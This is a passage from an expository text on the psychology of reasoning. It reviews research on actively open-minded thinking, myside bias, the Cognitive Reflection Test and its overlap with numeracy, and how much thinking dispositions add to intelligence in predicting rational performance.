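AOT should predict myside bias better than any other bias, since avoiding myside bias is close to what AOT means. Researchers often measure this bias by asking people to rate arguments for and against a policy. Suppose a supporter of the policy rates the arguments for it 5 out of 6 on average, and equally good arguments against it 3. The 2-point difference measures the supporter's myside bias. Other researchers ask people to list arguments, as in the Harvard study of bottle deposits, and count how many more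 they give for their own side.

In 2003 Toplak and Stanovich gave people the listing task on several issues. People listed more arguments for their own side, but the size of this bias was unrelated to actively open-minded thinking (AOT), dogmatism or need for cognition. Macpherson and Stanovich (2007) measured myside bias in both listing and evaluating arguments. Neither measure correlated significantly with AOT or need for cognition. Stanovich and West found negligible relationships in two more studies. In 2019 Eichmeier and Stenhouse, working in another laboratory, found no relationship between AOT and bias in ratings of argument strength. Stanovich and Toplak, who have spent decades developing AOT scales, call the failure of AOT to predict myside bias "very troubling".

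Their explanation is that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person. People who show strong myside bias on one issue do not tend to show it strongly on another, but some issues reliably provoke more of it than others. If that is right, there is little general tendency towards myside bias for any questionnaire to predict.

Stanovich and Toplak argue that myside bias arises from convictions, which people hold with emotion and treat as part of who they are. They imagine a visit to a planet just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor would readily accept this, but would argue back if the inhabitants said that left-handed people are morally inferior. Observation can settle the first claim but not the second. Similarly, anyone can look up whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but figures alone can't settle whether Americans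 spend too much on it.

AOT does predict belief bias, which involves facts rather than convictions. Consider the argument "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things". The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises allow for non-living things that need water. To see this, a person has to ignore what they know about roses. Ignoring a political or moral conviction is probably much harder. Baron's similar explanation is that people may sincerely endorse open-minded thinking and practise it in most matters, but make exceptions where they are strongly committed.

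Part of the puzzle comes from how myside bias is defined. Under Baron's broad definition, accepting the argument about roses because its conclusion is true arguably counts as myside bias, since it favours a possibility that already seems strong. AOT would then predict some myside bias and fail to predict it only where convictions are at stake. Those cases include much of politics, where an open-minded disposition would be especially valuable.

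Stanovich has also argued that myside bias is often not a mistake. If most of a person's beliefs have proved right so far, they have some reason to distrust a study that contradicts one of them. If so, a measure of good thinking need not predict who avoids the bias. This is a better defence of people who rate opposing evidence as weak than of people who fail to list it, since a person can list an argument without believing it.

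### Climate change and polarization

In 2016 Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported that open-minded thinking might even make political disagreement worse. The higher liberals and conservatives scored on a standard AOT measure, the more they disagreed about whether human-caused climate change is real, according to the abstract quoted in Hansen's *Perversions of open-minded thinking on climate change* (2016). One interpretation is that people who are good at reasoning use their skill to defend whatever their political group believes.

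Stenhouse and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2018 and found no significant interaction between AOT and ideology, so it is uncertain whether the gap widens with AOT. But neither team found that the gap narrows, which agrees with the research on myside bias.

Even if the gap does widen, high scorers may not be defending their side. In his *Comment on Kahan and Corbin* (2017), Baron suggested that AOT might mainly affect which political side people identify with. Suppose open-minded conservatives who come to accept climate science often stop calling themselves conservative. The open-minded people who still call themselves conservative would then mostly be those unconvinced by the evidence. High-scoring liberals and conservatives would be further apart, even though nobody's reasoning had become more biased.

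Pennycook and colleagues found another way the partisan gap can widen. They gave the "opinion" version of their scale to 778 Americans. AOT correlated with accepting that human activity contributes to global warming at 0.43 among Democrats, but at 0.09 among Republicans, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. High-scoring Democrats and Republicans therefore disagreed more than low-scoring ones, but only because acceptance rose with AOT among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans. Republicans' acceptance should have fallen as AOT rose if the open-minded ones were using their skill to defend the party's position.

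Pennycook and colleagues checked ten political opinions and found that only one, on capital punishment, correlated significantly with AOT in opposite directions in the two parties. None of the 13 scientific questions did. On less partisan questions, including vaccines and stem cell research, Republicans with higher AOT scores held more pro-science views too. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that open-minded thinking generally makes people more skilful partisans. Why AOT predicts so much less among Republicans is still unclear. Pennycook and colleagues consider whether some conservatives take "evidence" to be a liberal word, but they doubt it, because the CRT, which has no political content, also predicted less among Republicans.

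### Open-mindedness and liberalism

Liberals score higher on AOT scales than conservatives. The correlation is usually between 0.20 and 0.40, even when the scales omit the word "belief", so the scales may partly measure liberalism. In a 2025 chapter in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak looked for outcomes that would relate differently to AOT and liberalism. One such outcome was left-wing authoritarianism, a willingness to silence or coerce opponents for left-wing ends. Liberals score higher on it than conservatives, so if AOT scales measured only liberalism, people with high AOT scores should score higher on it too.

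Stanovich and Toplak also wrote or borrowed nine contested statements, most of them exaggerated or poorly supported, that they expected to tempt liberals. The table shows some results from their survey of 682 Americans, which used the 13-item scale. In the liberalism column, a positive number means liberals scored higher or agreed more.

| Measure or statement | Liberalism | AOT |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | −0.59 | −0.47 |
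| Left-wing authoritarianism | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the paranormal | −0.08 | −0.38 |
| Uncritical trust in government claims | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Telling true from false conspiracies | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| The Trump campaign staged the 2024 assassination attempt | 0.34 | −0.15 |
| Prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Most living white Americans descend from slave owners | 0.23 | −0.18 |
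| American institutions are designed to pay women substantially less for the same work | 0.39 | 0.01 |

AOT correlated negatively with both kinds of authoritarianism. Liberals were more likely to agree with each of the nine statements, but AOT had no significant positive correlation with any of them and a significant negative correlation with five. The scale therefore measures something other than liberalism, although the two correlated at 0.36 in this sample. Controlling for liberalism strengthens the correlation between AOT and believing that the Trump campaign staged the shooting from −0.15 to about −0.31, and the correlation between AOT and left-wing authoritarianism from −0.20 to about −0.35.

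It is less clear that high scorers are better at resisting their own side's claims, and research on myside bias suggests they are not. They may instead distrust sweeping statements, in which case they would reject these nine whichever side they came from. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need statements that appeal to conservatives. Stanovich and Toplak left these out because open-minded people might reject them either for being inaccurate or for being conservative, but controlling for ideology would help separate those reasons.

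Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and this habit alone could produce some of the negative correlations. Agreement counted as the credulous answer for all nine statements, and agreeing with reverse-scored items lowers a person's AOT score. The comparisons also did not control for intelligence. In *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, a news report on the journal version of the study, Dolan (2026) notes that Stanovich and Toplak plan to investigate whether the apparent benefits of AOT are a by-product of intelligence.

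A self-report scale can show that people who endorse open-minded standards differ from others in what they believe and sometimes, as in the studies by Haran and colleagues, in what they do. It cannot show whether they apply those standards to their own convictions, because someone who agrees that people should revise their opinions may be thinking of other people's opinions. Stanovich and Toplak therefore say that to learn how someone treats evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to start from a belief that person holds, present evidence against it and see how they respond.

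## Cognitive reflection and the tendency to check a first answer

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to question an appealing first answer before giving it. Psychologists usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which consists of three short word problems. Because people solve problems rather than describe themselves, the test avoids the main weakness of questionnaires. But solving them also takes arithmetic, and researchers disagree about how much of a person's score reflects checking.

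### The three problems

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the test with these problems:

1. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. If the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, what is the price of the ball?
2. Five machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. How long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets?
3. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long does it take to cover half the lake?

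The tempting answer to the first problem is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10,

which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answers to the other two problems are 100 minutes and 24 days. The correct answers are 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, and 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day.

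Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American undergraduates, in 35 studies. They solved an average of 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none and 17 percent solved all three. Average scores by school ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Most of the errors were the tempting answers. Some people who answered 5 cents had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, apparently because they hadn't noticed any reason to be careful. They guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent.

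Frederick then compared the choices of people who solved all three problems with those of people who solved none. Offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60 percent of the high scorers preferred to wait, compared with 35 percent of the low scorers. High scorers were also more willing to give up a sure $500 for a 15 percent chance of $1,000,000 (60 against 31 percent). Low scorers were cautious about gains but took risks to avoid losses. Only 19 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of winning $200 to a sure $100, but 54 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $100. High scorers did not show this pattern, with figures of 38 and 31 percent.

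These choices are weaker evidence of rationality than answers to the Linda problem, since someone who badly needs $500 has a good reason to take it. Frederick acknowledges that an option isn't right for everybody just because high scorers prefer it.

### A disposition or arithmetic?

Frederick described cognitive reflection as an "ability or disposition", which left open which of the two the Cognitive Reflection Test measures. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) valued the test as a measure of whether people avoid lazy thinking, rather than whether they say they do.

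This interpretation works best if the arithmetic is trivial. Frederick thought it was, because nearly everyone who avoided 10 cents answered 5 cents. People also did much better on a similar problem without a tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. However, *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) cites a later study in which 58 percent of answers to problems of this kind were wrong. Many people therefore find the arithmetic itself difficult.

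The opposing view is that the CRT is mostly a test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers. Sinayev and Peters count five published analyses of whether CRT and ordinary numeracy problems measure the same thing, four of which concluded that they do. They also cite Baron and colleagues, who found that the CRT predicted moral preferences no better than similar arithmetic problems without tempting answers did. If the tempting answers made the CRT a better predictor, the problems without them should have predicted less well. However, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues argued in 2016 that there was strong evidence that the CRT is more than another numeracy test.

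Scores on the cognitive reflection test (CRT) correlate moderately with numeracy and intelligence. Campitelli and Gerrans (2013), in *Does the cognitive reflection test measure cognitive reflection?*, found a correlation of 0.43 with numeracy and listed earlier estimates from 0.31 to 0.53. In Frederick's data, CRT scores correlated at 0.43 with a general intelligence test, 0.46 with the mathematical part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and 0.24 with the verbal part.

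These figures understate the overlap, because short tests are unreliable and random error weakens correlations. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Campitelli and Gerrans report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.66 for the CRT and 0.51 for their numeracy test, so the corrected correlation is 0.43 / √(0.66 × 0.51) ≈ 0.74. The correction is rough for such short tests, but it suggests that the CRT and numeracy are closely related but not the same.

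### Separating checking from calculation

Wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem help to distinguish a failure to check from a mistake in arithmetic. Someone who says the ball costs 10 cents probably didn't check, while someone who says 15 cents avoided the tempting answer but got the sum wrong. The usual scoring counts both as errors.

Campitelli and Gerrans built a mathematical model that treats them differently, and fitted it to the answers of 2,019 Australians. They assumed that everyone first thinks of the tempting answer, and then:

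1. The person sets that answer aside with probability τ (tau). Otherwise, they give it.
2. If they have set it aside, they use a correct method with probability μ (mu). Otherwise, they give some other wrong answer.

The tempting answer therefore has probability 1 − τ, the correct answer τ × μ, and any other error τ × (1 − μ). On the bat-and-ball problem, 74 percent of the Australians answered 10 cents, 21 percent 5 cents, and 6 percent something else. If everyone had the same probabilities, τ would be about 0.26 and μ about 0.78, so avoiding the tempting answer was much harder than doing the sum. For the widget problem, the same calculation gives a τ of about 0.59 and a μ of about 0.62, so that problem depends more on mathematics.

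In the full model, each person's μ depended on their score on three numeracy problems, and their τ depended on how well they resisted belief bias when judging four arguments. This model fitted the answers much better than one in which only numeracy mattered. Letting τ also depend on AOT improved the fit for men but not for women. The effect of AOT was small for both. Among people with equal scores on the other two tests, an AOT score one standard deviation higher went with a CRT score 0.12 standard deviations higher for men and 0.08 higher for women.

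The CRT therefore measures something that a three-item numeracy test misses, but it's less clear that this is a disposition to check a first answer. Campitelli and Gerrans did not measure intelligence, which probably also helps people judge arguments. Because they let numeracy affect only the second step, they could not test whether numeracy also helps people reject the tempting answer.

Sinayev and Peters tested this with 1,413 Americans and five CRT problems. They scored reflection as the share of answers that were not the tempting one, and calculation as the share of those answers that were correct. As in the Australian study, treating these as two abilities fitted the data better than treating them as one. But numeracy correlated with both calculation (0.57) and reflection (0.46). The correlation with reflection makes sense, since a person has to add $1.10 and $0.10 to see that the ball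 can't cost 10 cents.

Sinayev and Peters then asked which part of the CRT predicts good judgment. In their first study, people estimated the chances of events in their own lives. Some estimates can contradict each other, as when someone gives themselves an 80 percent chance of driving for five years without an accident and a 40 percent chance of having one in that time. People who scored higher on calculation made fewer such errors, but adding reflection scores did not improve the prediction of errors.

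The second study combined seven measures of biased judgment, including misplaced confidence, impatience and inconsistent choices between gambles. With intelligence, income, education, age and gender controlled for, reflection explained a further 0.4 percent of the variance, just short of statistical significance. Calculation then added about 1 percent and numeracy 2 percent, and reflection had no independent effect once calculation was included. Of the three, only numeracy independently predicted good financial outcomes, such as having retirement savings and avoiding payday loans.

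These results don't rule out a useful disposition to check. The reflection score was fairly unreliable, with an alpha of 0.54 in the first study, although the numeracy score was not much better. Almost all of the judgment tasks involved numbers, which favours numeracy as a predictor. Numeracy tests may also partly reward checking, because people who check their sums get more of them right. In that case, controlling for numeracy also removes some of the variation in the disposition to check. The results do show that a correlation between CRT scores and good decisions is not, by itself, evidence that checking matters.

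### People who are right from the start

Both models assume that everyone thinks of the tempting answer first. Researchers test this with a two-response method, in which people answer quickly, then answer again after thinking. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, used it in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. To limit deliberation, they set a deadline for the first answer and gave people something else to think about. Many people whose final answer was correct had also answered correctly the first time.

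If the correct answer, 5 cents, is the first to come to mind, a person has no impulse to resist, and we cannot tell from the answer whether they would have caught a mistake. The usual account still takes a correct answer to show that the person resisted an impulse. Campitelli and Gerrans's model would likewise count this person as having rejected 10 cents, so it probably overestimates how often people reject it.

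In the forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, the writer describes hating effortful thought but still getting two of the three problems right, thanks to well-trained intuitions about ratios and exponential growth. The exception is the bat-and-ball problem, where the wrong answer still comes to mind first.

Checking may still help people answer correctly. A deadline may not prevent all deliberation, and the crossed-out answers in Frederick's studies show that some people correct themselves. Bago and De Neys suggest that people who are right at first use the extra time to verify their answer, but someone with the same intuition who never verified it would get the same score.

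Intuition may also explain part of the link between ability and reasoning. As Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) point out, psychologists have commonly assumed that more able people reason better because they are better at correcting wrong intuitions. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) tested this with a method modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Reading the word interferes with naming the colour more than the reverse, which suggests that reading is more automatic.

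In their first experiment, 112 students judged arguments either by logic or by whether the conclusion was believable. When the two conflicted, as in the argument about roses, the lowest-scoring quarter of students did better when told to judge by belief. Higher-scoring students did better when told to judge by logic, so the logic seemed to interfere with their judging believability.

A second experiment, with 224 students, found the same pattern for problems in which statistics conflicted with stereotypes, even when half the students had to answer within about five seconds. This is good evidence that some people grasp logic and probability quickly. It is weaker evidence about reflection in particular, because Thompson and colleagues ranked students on a combination of intelligence, numeracy, CRT and AOT scores. The reasoning tasks also included no CRT problems, so the experiments do not show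 how people solve those.

### Familiar problems and less arithmetic

The original problems have become so well known that some people remember the answers. Sinayev and Peters note that the problems have appeared in newspapers, radio programmes, university courses and many online surveys, and that experience with them raises scores. Their second study avoided this difficulty because people took the test in 2006, a year after Frederick published it.

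Most people continued to give the tempting answer when Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) had them solve bat-and-ball problems repeatedly, in some cases with minimal feedback. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) used 100 such problems in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, and the people who learned were as likely to do so through sudden insight as through careful thought. Two people with the same score may therefore have reached it by remembering, by intuition or by checking.

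New problems solve the memory issue but may still depend on arithmetic. In one newer item, a student has both the 15th highest and the 15th lowest mark in a class, and the question is how many students there are. The answer is 29, not 30. Sinayev and Peters recommend problems that need no numerical skill. For example, if a runner overtakes the person in second place, what place is the runner in now? The answer is second, though "first" comes to mind. Such problems would be a purer test of checking, but they may not measure the same thing as the CRT. Baron and colleagues found that CRT problems had more in common with ordinary arithmetic than with verbal problems that have tempting answers.

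### Smaller errors in the same direction

People with high CRT scores can make more systematic errors, even when those errors are smaller. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, gave 80 students in Lisbon six problems about engineers, lawyers and other groups. In the classic version, people read a description of someone who sounds like an engineer, learn that most of the group are lawyers, and judge how likely the person is to be an engineer. That version has no single correct answer, because people aren't told how many engineers and lawyers fit the description.

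Ferreira and colleagues solved this by asking each student for those figures first. Suppose a student thought that 90 percent of engineers and 30 percent of lawyers enjoy science fiction and writing code. The researchers then described someone with those interests, drawn from a group of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers. By the student's figures, 9 of the engineers and 27 of the lawyers would fit, so the probability that this person is an engineer is 9 / 36, or 25 percent. For other problems, the researchers chose the group sizes so that the answer was 50 or 75 percent.

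The researchers measured errors in two ways. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. In the mean error, answers that are too high cancel out answers that are too low. Someone who is 20 points too high on one problem and 20 too low on the next has a mean absolute error of 20 but a mean error of 0. Someone who is 10 points too low both times has a mean absolute error of 10 and a mean error of −10.

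Students who solved five or six of the six CRT problems had a mean absolute error of 17 points, compared with 23 for those who solved none or one. But the high scorers' mean signed error was −12 points, compared with about −1 for the low scorers. High scorers were therefore closer to the right answer on a typical problem, while low scorers' mistakes largely cancelled out over several problems. Among students with equal CRT, intelligence and intuition scores, those with a greater need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed thinking more, had larger absolute errors.

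Ferreira and colleagues attribute the high scorers' pattern to giving the group sizes too little weight. This is doubtful, because ignoring the group sizes would not usually make answers too low. With the 90 and 30 percent figures, the 75 percent problem has 50 engineers and 50 lawyers, so a student who ignored the group sizes would still get it right. Answers that are too low there suggest that students gave the description too little weight. The sample was small, so the result needs repeating, but it is a reasonable warning that reflection can replace scattered errors with a consistent one, which matters when people average many judgments.

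### The dispositional share of a score

Only a minority of the variance in CRT scores can fairly be called dispositional. With an alpha of 0.66, about 34 percent of the variance is random error. Numeracy, which has a corrected correlation of 0.74 with CRT scores, accounts for about 55 percent of the rest, or 36 percent of the total. The remaining 30 percent or so includes the effects of intelligence, good intuitions and familiarity with the problems, as well as a disposition to check.

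CRT scores overlap much less with questionnaires. They correlated at 0.25 with AOT in the Australian sample and at 0.22 with need for cognition in Frederick's, or 5 to 6 percent of the variance, and some of that may come from intelligence. But questionnaires are poor measures of checking, and numeracy scores may include some of it, so checking could account for a larger share of the variance. A reasonable guess is between 5 and 30 percent, probably nearer 5.

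## What dispositions add to intelligence as predictors of rational performance

A thinking disposition helps to explain rational performance only if it improves on a prediction made from intelligence alone. Most studies find that it does, usually by a few percentage points of variance. The argument that dispositions matter has four premises:

1. Researchers measure the disposition separately from the performance it is supposed to predict.
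2. They control adequately for ability.
3. The tasks reward answers that really are rational.
4. Among people of equal ability, the disposition still predicts performance.

If all four are true, dispositions predict some of the variation in rational performance that ability does not. This wouldn't show that they cause good reasoning, because education, for example, could improve both people's reasoning and their scores on an open-mindedness questionnaire.

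### How much a second predictor adds

To calculate incremental validity, researchers compare the prediction from ability alone with the prediction from both measures. Suppose ability correlates at 0.45 with scores on a reasoning task, AOT correlates at 0.35 with the same scores, and ability and AOT correlate at 0.30 with each other. Ability alone then explains 0.45², or about 20 percent of the variance, and AOT alone explains about 12 percent. Because the two overlap, they explain less than 32 percent together:

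R² = (0.45² + 0.35² − 2 × 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.25

AOT therefore adds about 5 percentage points to what ability explains. The other 7 points that AOT explains overlap with what ability explains, and the correlations alone can't show which of the two is responsible for them.

Five points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 among people of equal ability. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the more open-minded half would score above the average for their ability level, compared with 42 percent of the less open-minded half. With a difference of this size between groups, open-mindedness is still a poor basis for judging any one person.

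### Studies that control for ability

In an early test in 1997, Stanovich and West gave people their new AOT questionnaire and asked them to rate the strength of arguments about public issues. They then estimated how closely each person's ratings followed the quality of the arguments, apart from the influence of the person's own opinions. Stanovich and Toplak report that people with higher AOT scores were moderately better at evaluating arguments, even when ability was held constant. This is compatible with the finding that AOT scores don't predict myside bias, since someone can tell strong arguments from weak ones and still rate their own side's too highly.

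In 2008 West, Toplak and Stanovich gave 793 students heuristics-and-biases problems and some logic problems in which the believable answer was wrong. Adding measures of actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition to cognitive ability improved the prediction of performance on both kinds of problem.

The 2011 study by Toplak, West and Stanovich shows more clearly how the predictors overlap. In a two-hour session, 346 students attempted 15 heuristics-and-biases problems and five logic problems, and the researchers combined the results into one score. The students also took ability tests covering vocabulary, visual patterns and working memory, along with the CRT and questionnaires on AOT, superstition and concern for the future consequences of their actions. The table divides the variance in the combined score.

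| Source of the prediction | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Ability only | 7.4 |
| CRT only | 10.8 |
| Questionnaires only | 1.6 |
| Shared by ability and CRT | 10.2 |
| Shared by ability and questionnaires | 2.8 |
| Shared by CRT and questionnaires | 0.5 |
| Shared by all three | 2.3 |
| Unexplained | 64.4 |

Ability explained 22.7 percent in total, the sum of the four rows that include it. The questionnaires added 2.1 points to that, and the CRT then added another 10.8. The CRT's unique contribution was larger than that of the ability tests. The questionnaires did somewhat better on the heuristics-and-biases problems alone, adding 4 points even after the CRT and all the other tests. They added nothing significant on the logic problems.

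The CRT's 10.8 points cannot be credited entirely to a disposition because, as Toplak and colleagues accept, the test is partly a measure of rational thinking itself. Its problems have tempting wrong answers, as many heuristics-and-biases problems do, so the result is partly one reasoning test predicting another. Toplak and colleagues also did not control for numeracy, which accounts for much of the variation in CRT scores.

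A later study, *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* (2023), did control for numeracy, as well as ability and knowledge of the relevant rule, and found that AOT predicted accuracy better than cognitive reflection did. It used ratio-bias problems, in which people compare, for example, 9 winning tickets in 100 with 1 in 10. The first option is tempting because it has more winners, but its odds are worse. Only AOT predicted how sensitive people were to the conflict between the tempting answer and the correct one. Controlling for numeracy may have removed the CRT's earlier advantage, although we can't tell from a single type of problem.

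The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery that Stanovich, West and Toplak published in 2016, covers the widest variety of tasks. Its 20 subtests range from probabilistic reasoning to avoiding overconfidence. According to Stanovich and Toplak, scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated with performance on all 20 subtests and improved predictions based on cognitive ability alone for 17 of them.

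Few questionnaires predict so many different things. But the count of 17 does not show how large the improvements were, and even a tiny improvement is statistically significant in a big enough sample. Some of the subtests are also questionnaires, such as one on conspiracy beliefs, and it is less surprising that actively open-minded thinking predicts answers to those than that it predicts success on a probability problem.

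### Skills that only some people use

Adding up variance in this way assumes that a disposition helps everyone equally, whatever their abilities. Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, instead tested whether people need both ability and the right dispositions to use their numeracy. He gave 216 undergraduates four types of problem, including ratio-bias problems. The tempting answer was wrong in half of the problems and correct in the other half, as when the larger set of tickets also offers the better odds.

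In Klaczynski's study, students solved 34 to 49 percent of the problems with a tempting wrong answer, depending on the type, and 87 to 92 percent of the problems without one. Klaczynski measured their dispositions with 52 items on flexible thinking, need for cognition, impulsive decisions and similar tendencies. Disposition scores correlated at 0.36 with success on the problems with a tempting wrong answer, almost as strongly as ability (0.38) and numeracy (0.39).

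Klaczynski's correlations imply that ability and numeracy together explained about 23 percent of the variance, and that dispositions added about 6 percentage points, roughly three times what the questionnaires added to ability in the 2011 study. Dispositions may have added more because Klaczynski's questionnaire covered more of those relevant to the problems.

Dispositions did not predict success on the problems where the tempting answer was correct, as one would expect if dispositions help people set a tempting answer aside. However, nearly everyone solved these problems, which left little variation to predict, and ability and numeracy didn't predict success either.

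The benefit of numeracy depended on students' ability and dispositions. Among students well above average in both, those who scored 3.5 points higher on the 20-item numeracy test had a success rate about 9 percentage points higher on the problems with a tempting wrong answer. Among equally able students with low disposition scores, the same difference in numeracy went with a success rate only about 3 percentage points higher, which is hard to distinguish from no difference. Numeracy made no clear difference among students of low ability, whatever their dispositions.

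This makes sense if people have to notice that a problem calls for arithmetic, and keep the details in mind, before knowing the arithmetic can help. A disposition could then matter more than its own share of variance suggests, because it determines whether people use what they know. But the evidence is weak. The three-way interaction added only 2.1 points and was barely statistically significant. A sample of 216 is also too small to show that numeracy is useless to students with low disposition scores.

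### Forecasting and decisions in life

Forecasting tournaments score people's predictions against actual events, which avoids arguments about the wording of puzzles. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people had made about 199 world events over two years. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT), cognitive ability and political knowledge all predicted accuracy. AOT was a weak predictor, with a correlation of about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for a test of abstract reasoning. It explained only about 1 percent of the variance in accuracy, even before any control for ability.

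The forecasters were mostly bright, interested volunteers, so they probably varied less in open-mindedness than the general population. How often they updated their forecasts predicted accuracy far better than the questionnaire did. Frequent updating may be open-minded thinking in practice, but it also takes free time and an interest in the news.

Haran and colleagues tested several traits, including grit and the tendency to hold out for the best option, and only actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted accuracy. This suggests that AOT is the most useful of these traits for forecasting, but it doesn't show how much AOT adds to intelligence as a predictor.

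Some evidence suggests that good judgment on laboratory tasks carries over into everyday life. In 2007 Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff found that people who did better on seven decision-making tasks reported fewer of the bad experiences that tend to follow poor decisions, even when ability and social background were controlled for. But the tasks measured performance, so the finding is about the consequences of rational performance rather than the dispositions behind it.

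There is less evidence that dispositions themselves improve people's lives. In 2016 Juanchich and colleagues found that CRT scores predicted the outcomes of real-life decisions, but not beyond what personality and decision-making styles predicted. Sinayev and Peters likewise found no independent link between reflection and good financial outcomes.

### Questionnaires that resemble the outcome

One of the three questionnaires in the 2011 study asked about superstition, with items such as "The number 13 is unlucky". Agreeing with that statement shows a false belief more than a way of thinking. Someone who believes in luck may also commit the gambler's fallacy, for example by expecting tails after a run of heads. Two of the 15 problems tested for this fallacy, so some of the 2.1 points the questionnaires added may come from one belief about chance predicting another.

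Overlap between the actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale and the outcome it predicts is less of a risk when the outcome is a puzzle. A person can agree that one should consider new possibilities without knowing whether a 9 in 100 chance is better than a 1 in 10 chance. Overlap is a greater risk when the outcome is another questionnaire, but Stanovich and Toplak checked one possible source of it and found that AOT items that don't mention revising beliefs correlated just as strongly with superstition and conspiracy beliefs as items that do.

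A more serious doubt is whether the questionnaire measures how people actually think. *The use of alternative reasons in probabilistic judgment* (Baron and Gürçay-Morris, 2023) compared a questionnaire about good thinking with a behavioural measure of AOT. Training improved scores on both, but otherwise the two did not correlate. People who score high on the questionnaire may therefore do well for some other reason, such as having learned at school both what good thinking looks like and how to solve the problems.

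The main measures of thinking dispositions have opposite weaknesses. Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are clearly separate from the reasoning tasks but may be only weakly related to behaviour, although people with high AOT scores in the study by Haran and colleagues did look at the objects more often before answering. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures behaviour directly, but its problems are much like the ones it is supposed to predict performance on.

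### Errors that may be reasonable answers

Critics of heuristics-and-biases research argue that many supposed errors, like the most common answer to the Linda problem, are sensible answers to a different question. If so, a disposition that predicts the answer scored as correct may only predict whether people interpret the question as psychologists do.

Stanovich and West replied by comparing people who gave different answers. If the popular answer came from the better reading of the question, able and thoughtful people should give it more often than others. In 1998 they gave the Linda problem to 150 students and found the reverse. The 121 who committed the conjunction fallacy averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who avoided it, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Students who answered both wordings of a framing problem consistently also had higher ability than those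 whose choices changed.

The same test sometimes favors a different answer from the official one. In the virus-test problem, the correct answer is about 2 percent, and any answer under 10 percent was counted as correct. Stanovich and West found that students who answered over 90 percent had higher ability than those who answered under 10 percent.

The arithmetic behind the 2 percent is correct, so the problem more likely lies in the scoring. A student who repeated the test's 5 percent error rate, or the infection rate of 1 in 1,000, would also have answered under 10 percent and been marked correct. The students who were marked correct made the least use of statistical information on other problems, which supports this explanation. Scoring of this kind makes it harder to detect any real contribution from ability or dispositions.

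A critic could still object that intelligence tests also reward people for guessing what an examiner wants, so high scorers might prefer the official answer to the Linda problem without being more rational. Stanovich and Toplak respond that the tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so that people have to decide whether they face a story or a question about probability. They argue that people often face the same decision in modern life, for example when a salesperson offers an extended warranty on a $150 device.

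This is a good defence of the tasks as a group, especially because performance on such tasks predicts how people's decisions turn out. It is less convincing for any single problem, because people are usually right to treat a description of a person as ordinary conversation.

People who failed one problem in the 2011 study tended to fail others, which would not happen if the errors were only momentary lapses. Of the 105 correlations between pairs of problems, 86 were positive, though only 39 were significantly so. The errors are therefore consistent enough for a disposition to help predict them, but the problems have too little in common for any one disposition to predict all of them well.

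### Student samples

Most of these studies tested students whom universities had selected partly for ability. When people differ little in ability, ability can't predict much, so dispositions may look more important than they are. Stanovich and West reply that the correlations between intelligence and rational thinking allow large discrepancies between the two, even after a statistical correction for the narrow range of ability.

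The narrow range of ability also has only a small effect on the variance that AOT adds. In the worked example, if ability varied only two-thirds as much among the students as in the general population, the correlation between ability and task scores would be about 0.60 in the general population instead of 0.45. Ability would then explain 36 percent of the variance instead of 20 percent, and AOT would add about 4 percentage points instead of 5. A wider range of ability increases the total variance in task scores, but it doesn't change how well AOT predicts differences in scores among people of equal ability.

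This calculation assumes that universities select for ability alone. If they also favour open-minded applicants, AOT will be a weaker predictor in student samples than in the general population. In the research that Stanovich and Toplak review, the correlation between AOT and superstition was −0.44 in a university sample and −0.59 in an online sample.

The calculation also treats the ability test as a perfect measure of ability. A short test of vocabulary and patterns misses some differences in ability. If AOT scores partly reflect those differences, some of the 4 points are due to ability.

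## Whether the added prediction survives imperfect measurement

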